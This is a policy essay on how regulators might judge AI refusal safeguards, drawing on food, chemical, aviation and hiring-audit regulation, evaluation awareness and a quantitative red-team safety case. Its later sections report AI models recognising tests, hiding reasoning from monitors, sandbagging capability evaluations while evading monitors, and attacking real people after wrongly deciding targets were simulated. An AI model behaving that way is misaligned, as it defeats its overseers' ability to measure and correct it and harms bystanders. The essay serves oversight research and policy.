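An official can audit approvals more easily than refusals, and can check that people who left an approved firm have lost their logins. But the official needs records of approved users' conversations to find out what they did with the model. Anthropic's terms allow customers with a data-retention exemption to use the programme's models without leaving those records.

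## Rules that make firms manage their own risks

Refusals and access restrictions fail in different ways, and which works better can change with each new model and use. A legislature that wrote one into law might therefore pick the wrong one. It could instead require each developer to study its own risks, choose its safeguards and justify the choice, which is largely how the EU's code of practice works. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have used such management-based rules since the 1990s, with mixed results.

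### When a duty to plan makes sense

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the best kind of rule depends mostly on how much firms differ and how cheaply officials can measure results. The choice matters only because rules are costly to research, write and enforce. If firms use similar equipment that changes slowly, officials can identify a good precaution once and require everyone to adopt it. If officials can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, they can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. The case for requiring firms to plan is strongest when firms vary a lot and results are hard to measure. This approach also relies on firms knowing more than officials about what could go wrong in their own operations.

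Refusals fit this description only partly. Few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods, so they vary much less than food processors do. The variation is mostly over time and between products, as with OpenAI's switch to safe-completion training and Fable 5.1's weaker refusals outside Anthropic's own chat product. A law that regulated something more stable, such as how vetted users log in, might last longer than one that named a training method.

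Officials can measure how strong refusals are, but nobody can observe in advance the result that matters, which is whether anyone uses a model to cause a disaster. Refusal rates are easy to obtain but are weak evidence of how well refusals withstand skilled attackers. Timing expert attacks is more informative, but experts are scarce. Chemical regulators have even less to work with, since no simple laboratory test can show whether a plant handles its chemicals safely. Targets should therefore play a larger role in regulating refusals than they would in the cases that fit the theory most clearly.

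The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. It knows how it trained the model, what its classifiers block and what its customers ask, but not all the model's weaknesses, which is why outsiders such as Amazon's researchers and the UK AI Security Institute keep finding them. Intelligence agencies may also know more than any company about who wants to misuse a model. A plan based only on what the developer knows would miss some of the risk.

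### Why firms might avoid looking for problems

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to work out what a regulator has to enforce. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. If it does, it discovers *M*, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. When it decides whether to plan, it knows only the expected value of that gain, E(*M*). The regulator can set an expected penalty *P*₁ for failing to plan and another, *P*₂, for planning without following through. With no penalties, the firm plans only if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and follows through only if *M* is positive. This gives four cases, shown here with invented examples from AI:

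| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(*M*) > *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Nothing | Looking for faults that crash the service |
| No, E(*M*) < *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Planning | An expensive search that happens to find a cheap, popular fix |
| Yes, E(*M*) > *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan | Routine research on jailbreaks that leads to a filter which blocks paying customers |
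| No, E(*M*) < *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Both | A costly search for rare misuse that leads to a delayed release |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the second case. It requires factories to write plans for using fewer chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because buying fewer chemicals often saves money.

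Stronger safeguards against misuse rarely save a developer money. They use computing power and turn away customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A developer has some selfish reason to prevent a disaster, which could ruin the company, but it would not bear all the harm. Refusals therefore usually belong in the last row of the table, which Coglianese and Lazer consider the most common case.

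Requiring firms to fix the problems they find, without also requiring them to look, can make matters worse. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million, so it would pay up to $100,000 to plan. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, the expected gain from planning becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A developer that would have to delay a release if its testers found a universal jailbreak has the same reason to test less thoroughly. A regulator therefore has to enforce the testing as well as the fixes.

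California's SB 53 gives officials little power over the quality of the analysis behind a developer's framework. Coglianese and Lazer predict that when a regulator can't evaluate the planning, firms will tend to choose plans that minimise their own costs. For an AI developer, the cheaper plan will often be refusals and classifiers, because they let it sell to everyone, while vetted access shrinks its market. A poorly enforced management-based rule will therefore favour refusals, even if its text is neutral between the two.

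### What happened in meat plants

The US meat rule of 1996 made each plant plan its own controls. It addressed bacterial contamination, which inspectors could not detect by their traditional method of examining carcasses by sight and smell. Laboratory tests could detect bacteria, but plants sometimes had to ship meat before the results came back.

After the rule took effect, the US Department of Agriculture found that *Salmonella* had become about 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product. Recorded illness from seven food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons don't control for other causes. One likely cause is that the department also set *Salmonella* limits and tested meat against them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from planning. The figures are better evidence for combining plans with a measured target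 than for planning alone.

The plans were poor. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly under 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors were present at every plant, but they were trained to check only whether workers followed the plan, not whether it was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan.

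Seafood inspectors had even less evidence. They visited each processor about once a year to examine one product line, and about half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply with it.

AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake. An official can confirm in an hour that a classifier is running, but needs much more skill to notice that a developer's risk analysis covers questions typed into a chatbot and omits agents that work for hours with tools. The meat reviewers found similar gaps in nearly every plant.

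### Fourteen states and 31,000 factories

The best evidence that planning rules work comes from pollution regulation. Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 factories over time and compared those covered by the laws with those that weren't. The covered factories cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to produce less pollution in the first place.

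In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash cite an earlier presentation of Bennear's work, which found that factories under the laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories elsewhere.

The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than the meat figures. Massachusetts partly credited its law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also beat the national average, including some without a comparable law. Bennear's design can separate a law's effect from such regional trends much better than one state's totals can.

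However, the data came from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Bennear also found that factories changed their production methods, which makes it less likely that only the reported figures improved.

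How long the effect lasts is less certain. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), by a US National Academies committee, cites Bennear's paper among others for the concern that such gains are hard to sustain. Once a firm has solved the easy problems, planning can turn into paperwork. Some participants at the conference summarised by Coglianese and Nash expected the opposite, because what a firm learns from planning may help most when it next designs a product or process. AI developers release new models every few months, so they could apply what they learn quickly, but they would also run out of easy fixes sooner.

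Other kinds of management programme have done less well. Coglianese and Nash report that many of the improvements in a voluntary federal scheme for metal finishers came before the scheme began. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had required them to adopt environmental management systems reported better results on energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference in other areas. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies should be used more but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

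Many conference participants also thought that the biggest environmental improvements require large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would bring these about. If the same is true of AI, a duty to plan might lead a developer to improve its classifiers but would rarely lead it to keep a profitable model from the public. A regulator that wants vetted access for the most dangerous capabilities will probably have to require it directly.

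### The case for leashes

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that management-based rules suit AI better than fixed ones. They use "guardrails" to mean laws that specify how developers must build a system or what it must achieve. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for officials to write such laws well. A "leash" lets a company explore, but only while its staff keep watch. The company would document its system's purpose and how it might fail, test it, correct problems and repeat the process. The law could also require testers to attack the system and give regulators access to the records.

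The rules would be stricter for more dangerous systems. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking what is the worst that could happen. For a film recommender, the worst might be that customers cancel their subscriptions. For systems that could do more harm, or that use methods with a bad record, the law could require more frequent monitoring or the regulator's approval of the company's plan.

Coglianese and Crum don't object to the refusals and filters that AI companies often call guardrails, and they expect companies on a leash to install some. Their argument counts against a company that adds a filter and then stops paying attention, and against a law that allows this. They also accept narrow fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

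They admit that good results are "never guaranteed" and that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions". Coglianese says much the same in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, and adds that the evidence for long-term benefits is less clear. These sources are not independent, because Coglianese co-wrote the original theory and the survey of environmental programmes and sat on the National Academies committee. Bennear's study is therefore especially valuable as a separate test.

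The argument is strongest for AI as a whole, which includes cancer screening, self-driving cars and hiring software, but a law about weapons and hacking would cover perhaps a dozen companies and a short list of dangers. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tasks, such as automatic braking, but consider them harder to apply to general-purpose models. Yet refusing to help with a particular class of weapon is a fairly narrow task, even for a general-purpose model. A regulator could set a minimum standard for that task and leave the company to plan for everything else.

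### Who reads the plan

Under a management-based rule, a developer may rely on refusals if it can justify doing so. Two companies could install identical classifiers, but one might have a good justification because it spent months attacking them and fixing the weaknesses it found, while the other only tested them with a list of plainly worded questions. The rule protects the public only if someone can recognize a bad justification and reject it.

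Regulators of dangerous industries have organised this check in several ways. As the Transportation Research Board describes, Britain and Norway require offshore oil operators to defend their safety plans before starting work. Both keep large expert staffs to examine the plans, and they send people to watch how operators carry them out. The US pipeline regulator inspects plans only after they are in use, which takes fewer people. The US offshore regulator, which has trouble hiring experts, requires an outside audit within two years and every three years after that.

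Coglianese and Lazer's analysis favours approval in advance when the criteria for a good plan are unclear and firms have a reason to hide problems. Both are true of AI safeguards. Cost, the usual objection, is a much weaker one for AI because there are only a dozen or so leading developers, whereas the US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites. Speed is a harder problem, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. An audit every three years would miss most of its products, and a slow approval process could delay repairs as well as releases. A regulator could reserve full approval for models with new dangerous capabilities and require only new results from test attacks for smaller updates.

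Outside auditors would help with the workload, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors who depend on firms for business have some incentive to be lenient. So the regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

Vague words such as "appropriate" make a rule hard to enforce, but a rule that lists every step leaves companies no freedom to find better ones. The US pipeline regulator has been adding detail because operators found its requirements ambiguous, while Britain and Norway have kept theirs general so that operators take responsibility for safety. Britain and Norway can do this because experts read the operators' plans. An AI regulator with a small staff would need more precise rules.

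### Learning from disasters that haven't happened

Meat plants get regular feedback from samples that test positive for *Salmonella*, and factories get it from the releases they report. An AI-assisted epidemic might never happen, or might happen once, so neither a developer nor a regulator could learn much by waiting to see whether the developer's plan worked.

Suppose good planning halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 90% with the bad plan (0.99^10) and 95% with the good one (0.995^10), so ten quiet years would be almost no evidence of which plan was in force. The Transportation Research Board warns that regulators can mistake such a quiet period for success. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, President Obama said technology had made offshore drilling significantly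 safer.

This problem affects every kind of rule, since officials would find it just as hard to tell whether compulsory identity checks had prevented an epidemic. But it weakens the case for management-based rules in particular, because their best results involve frequent harms and there is less evidence about rare accidents. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal planning rules dates only from 1992.

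Studying near misses can partly make up for the rarity of disasters. The US offshore regulator set up a confidential system for reporting them, and Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for AI incidents. Refusals are easier to test than oil rigs, because testers can make them fail on purpose without hurting anyone. If a classifier misses 4% of attacks, about 40 of 1,000 independent attempts should succeed, compared with about 20 for a classifier that misses 2%. A regulator could detect that difference in days, but it might wait a century for enough disasters to compare two plans.

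But a successful jailbreak is only a sign of danger, and no one knows how many jailbreaks correspond to one disaster. The Transportation Research Board cautions that data on near misses may be too loosely related to major accidents to support enforceable targets, though they can still help regulators and firms see whether their efforts are working. It also warns against measuring whatever is easiest to measure, which for refusals would be how models answer plainly worded questions. People may also disagree about how serious a known failure is. In June 2026 the US government treated Amazon's bypass of Fable as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it harmless. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as one.

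## How documents come to stand in for working safeguards

When nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one, a company can meet a management-based rule with documents and procedures that protect nobody. This is called *paper compliance*, and it can happen without anyone lying. Refusals are especially prone to it because a developer can easily describe them in a policy or report them as a percentage.

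### Why courts and inspectors accept paper

American law often reduces a company's liability for wrongdoing if it can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct, staff training and a complaints procedure. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues that courts and agencies can rarely tell whether a programme works, especially after something has gone wrong, and that its outward signs are "easily mimicked". A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme that looks right, carry on as before, and pay less if caught.

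Krawiec's main example is workplace harassment. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend against some claims partly by showing they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. Some lower courts came close to treating a written policy as enough, though the Supreme Court never said it was. In a 2002 case, an employer won because it had a policy, a two-hour training session, and a complaints procedure that the employee hadn't used. In another case, a court held that an employer with only a general non-discrimination policy could never show reasonable care. Some employers escaped liability for proven harassment that was repeated and severe.

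Honest firms also have to buy compliance programmes, since going without one is risky. Krawiec found little evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, though that was in 2003. Krawiec also accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law. The argument about incentives holds even if many programmes are useful, as long as courts can't tell which ones are.

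The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a version of this problem that doesn't require bad faith. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do. Many created special offices, written rules and grievance procedures. Edelman called these *symbolic structures* because they displayed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Personnel managers and lawyers spread them from firm to firm until they looked like the normal way to comply. Edelman and colleagues later examined about a thousand federal court opinions and reported in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) that judges had increasingly deferred to such structures, which meant that employers had helped define the standard courts applied to them.

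The same thing could happen in AI law, since the EU's code of practice defines "best practice" by what developers themselves accept. Officials may come to treat refusals and a classifier as "appropriate" safeguards before anyone has shown that they are enough.

The LSE credits Michael Power, an accounting professor there, with being the first to identify the rapid spread of auditing as a way of governing organisations, in *The Audit Explosion* and *The Audit Society*. Auditors can't recheck everything an organisation does, so they examine its own system of checks. In a hospital, for example, an auditor might confirm that every ward keeps a hand-washing log and that a manager reviews it each month. The logs could be in order while infections rose, and the audit would miss the rise because the auditor never looked at the patients. This kind of audit is cheap and sometimes the only practical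 one, but readers can easily mistake a report on the system for a report on the results. Anthropic's yearly outside check on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* carries this risk because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

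*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a lawyer's investigation of the loss for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a document to complete. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer when it handed over the work. One of those hazards was the hot-air duct that probably ignited the leaking fuel. The ministry's team then rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Each organisation could assume that another had done the difficult thinking, and all three signatures made the case look stronger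 than it was.

The aircraft's safety case took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. It probably did more harm than having none. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that it gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the aircraft's actual safety. Haddon-Cave told an oil industry conference in 2013 that the exercise had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe" (Judiciary UK, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*).

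An AI developer that writes its own framework and then grades itself is in a similar position to BAE. For the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised two of its own capability thresholds, argued that its models were acceptably safe, and judged the overall risk. The report also includes a review of part of that argument, written by Claude, the model family under assessment.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on models acting against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor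 changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

METR's review of Anthropic's argument was much better than the review of the Nimrod safety case. METR read the argument, and Anthropic disclosed some of its weak points, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. But QinetiQ could have found the gaps in the Nimrod case just by reading BAE's reports, which marked the hazards as open. A reviewer who has only the developer's report can find a bad inference in it, but not a jailbreak that the developer never looked for.

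*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes assessors who would work inside the company, reviewing how it has configured the classifiers that screen its agents' activity and testing whether those settings catch misuse. An auditor of the kind Power described would only review the configuration.

AI companies can also assume that their models are "safe anyway", as people did with the Nimrod. A company whose last three models caused no known disaster can easily believe that the fourth is safe too, and treat the tests of its refusals as a formality. The more capable the new model is, the less anyone can infer about it from the old record.

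### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools. They must hire an independent auditor each year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

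For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

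The results that employers did publish were very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an unfavourable report before the students began their search. The researchers couldn't prove employers were hiding bad results, but employers had a good reason to. The researchers put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

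In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The agency relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025).

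A developer that publishes a refusal rate has usually chosen the questions, their wording, the version of the model to test, and which results to publish. In Karne's experiment, the same model refused 98% of harmful requests in their bluntest wording and 47% in their mildest. A company could truthfully publish either figure.

Excluding a few questions can also turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a model refuses 282 of 300 forbidden questions, or 94%, and the pass mark is 95%, as in China's standard. If the company says that four of the questions the model answered were ambiguous and removes them, the score rises to 282 out of 296, or 95.3%. The four questions might really be ambiguous. New York's rules similarly let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios in the published audits on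 those grounds, many of them for indigenous groups.

If a developer knows the test questions in advance, it can train a model to refuse every one and learn almost nothing about how the model would respond to a new question on the same subject. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since developers work on whatever their tests show to be weak, and a popular test shapes the training of every model tested on it. The score then improves faster than the safeguard does, and outsiders who see only the final percentage can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

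### Volkswagen's software and models that recognise a test

US regulators used to test new cars' emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

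The laboratory tests accurately measured what the cars emitted in the laboratory, so repeating them would have confirmed the results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

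Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will break out of its limits to complete a task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this work. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after being told about a monitor.

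The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos behaved differently in 96% of cases, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then decide that it probably isn't, or decide that it is and act no differently. Anthropic has published a closer measure of whether this awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave hardly any estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

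A model that thinks it is in a test may behave worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

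None of this work directly measures refusals to users. The technical report behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is about monitoring agents on long tasks. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos refuses dangerous questions only when it suspects a test.

A model can recognise a test only from something in its input, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from the steering wheel. If a tester uses an ordinary account on the public product and types what an ordinary user might type, the model has little evidence of a test, and would be just as likely to mistake a real user's identical message for one. Test recognition is therefore a fairly small problem for single questions sent this way. It is a bigger problem when the developer tests the model outside the finished product with a well-known list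 of blunt questions, because a model that recognises the list might refuse more often than it would in normal use.

Refusals can make counts of test awareness misleading. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned being tested about 30% more than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and changes in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

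Safety classifiers are less exposed than refusals because a separate system makes the decision, regardless of what the main model believes. For a product like Fable, which relies heavily on classifiers, the 96% figure is only a modest reason to doubt the results on ordinary questions. A classifier can still do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones, but that problem comes from testing with known questions.

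The finding matters most for tests of whether a model will help a user carry out a long attack. Testers usually have to build an artificial network for this, with clues that it is fake, such as companies with no history or servers nobody uses. A regulator therefore can't be sure that a model that refuses to continue in the test would also refuse on a real network, and if the model does continue, the developer may argue that it knew the targets were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This is right, since Mythos 5 used the same reasoning about real people.

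A model that recognizes a test could also prevent safeguards from being required. Company frameworks usually require safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability, so a model that deliberately did badly on the capability test might never trigger that requirement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can do this when prompted, in ways that evade monitors designed to catch it. The finding does not show that the model would do so unprompted.

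Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings to detect unexpressed awareness of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. This is closer to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, although the environments are still simulated.

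### What paperwork can do

Documents can also make a company safer. Writing down every hazard makes somebody think about each one. After a fatal rail crash, the British judge Lord Cullen said that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk", according to Human Factors 101. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, despite having seen one of the worst. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and singled out a new approach to safety cases among them. Bennear's study of factories found that a duty to plan was followed by cuts in pollution.

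New York's law also had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, though it used them elsewhere. State auditors could find 17 potential problems only because employers had published something to check. If a developer has to record how it tested its refusals, a later investigator can check those records too. But the city agency had found one problem in the same 32 documents, so the value of records depends heavily on who reads them. The agency has since agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which would give it better evidence than documents.

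The reasons for distrusting refusals may also apply to access restrictions. An approval file can contain a passport scan, a company registration and a signed promise to run background checks, while a dozen contractors share the login. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the environment had an internet connection even though the instructions said it had none, and nobody noticed for months.

An open connection is easier to detect than a weak refusal, since one attempt to reach an outside address can reveal it. It is harder to check that only approved users have access, because the login records look the same whether the approved person or a colleague is using the account.

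## What evidence to require before refusals count

A regulator that won't accept refusals without evidence that they work has to decide what that evidence should be, preferably before a developer asks for approval. Testers already have methods for producing much of it, but deciding how good the results must be is harder.

### The UK institute's five steps

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step method that the British government's AI Security Institute published in February 2025. First, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. For example, if its usage policy forbids cyberattacks, it might require the safeguards to prevent them. Second, it lists the safeguards that stop people with access from getting harmful output, those that deny people access altogether, and those that keep the other safeguards working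 as attacks change. Third, it gathers evidence, with outsiders either running the tests or checking them. Fourth, it plans regular retests. Fifth, it writes an argument that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute would like developers to show this argument to outsiders and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed.

This method puts refusals and identity checks in one plan, so an official can see how much of the protection depends on each. But the method has no pass mark. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk.

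### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

One answer is the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute. It converts the effort needed to get past the safeguards into an estimate of yearly harm. The attacker it models has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts on the danger first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps to causing that harm. A red team of hired attackers then tries to get the protected model to answer them, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The results give a curve for each attacker that shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given amount of work.

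Testers would spend much of the test locked out if the developer banned their accounts, so the developer lets them continue and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A second team measures this delay by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

The testers earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the company, because a bored tester, or one who wants the product to launch, will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. They can also search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as a criminal could.

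The next step is a formula for the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts each year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and again with no model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

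Safeguards enter the formula by slowing the attacker down. If a novice makes *Q* requests a week, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, a novice using an unprotected model needs 100 requests over 10 weeks to reach a 5% chance of success. The red team's results suggest that the safeguards would add 15 weeks, so the novice would need 25 weeks to reach the same chance. Of the 20 people who try each year, experts think 20% would persist for 10 weeks but only 2% for 25. If nobody succeeds earlier, the unprotected model leads to 20 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. The protected model leads to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If novices without AI would succeed 0.01 times a year, the safeguards cut the number of successes the model adds from 0.19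 to 0.01 a year.

After release, the red team keeps searching, and the developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that nobody could fix. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need time to use the model's help.

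Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but that is difficult for the input that matters most in the example, because experts can only guess how long attackers will persist. If 6% of attackers, rather than 2%, would last 25 weeks, the added risk is 0.05, five times the original estimate.

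The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. News of one would probably tempt people who had never considered it. They would all use the same jailbreak, so their attempts would not be independent, although the simulation assumes they are.

Other assumptions have also become weaker. One is that testers are more skilled than attackers, but tools can now generate universal jailbreaks automatically, and a novice with such a tool might do better than a hired expert. Clymer and colleagues also argue that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because models did not then seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Newer models often recognise tests, so a developer would now need stronger evidence that a model behaves the same way in both settings.

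The argument covers only novices and harm that takes weeks of help. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. For slower ones, their model is useful even if nobody believes the final figure, because an official can change one input at a time and see which one decides the result. If approval depends on attackers giving up before week 25, the official knows to question that assumption.

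### Scoring a jailbreak

A safety case also has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Two weeks after the US government acted against Fable 5, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the exact severity of Amazon's bypass was still disputed. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to give companies and governments a common way to settle how severe a jailbreak is.

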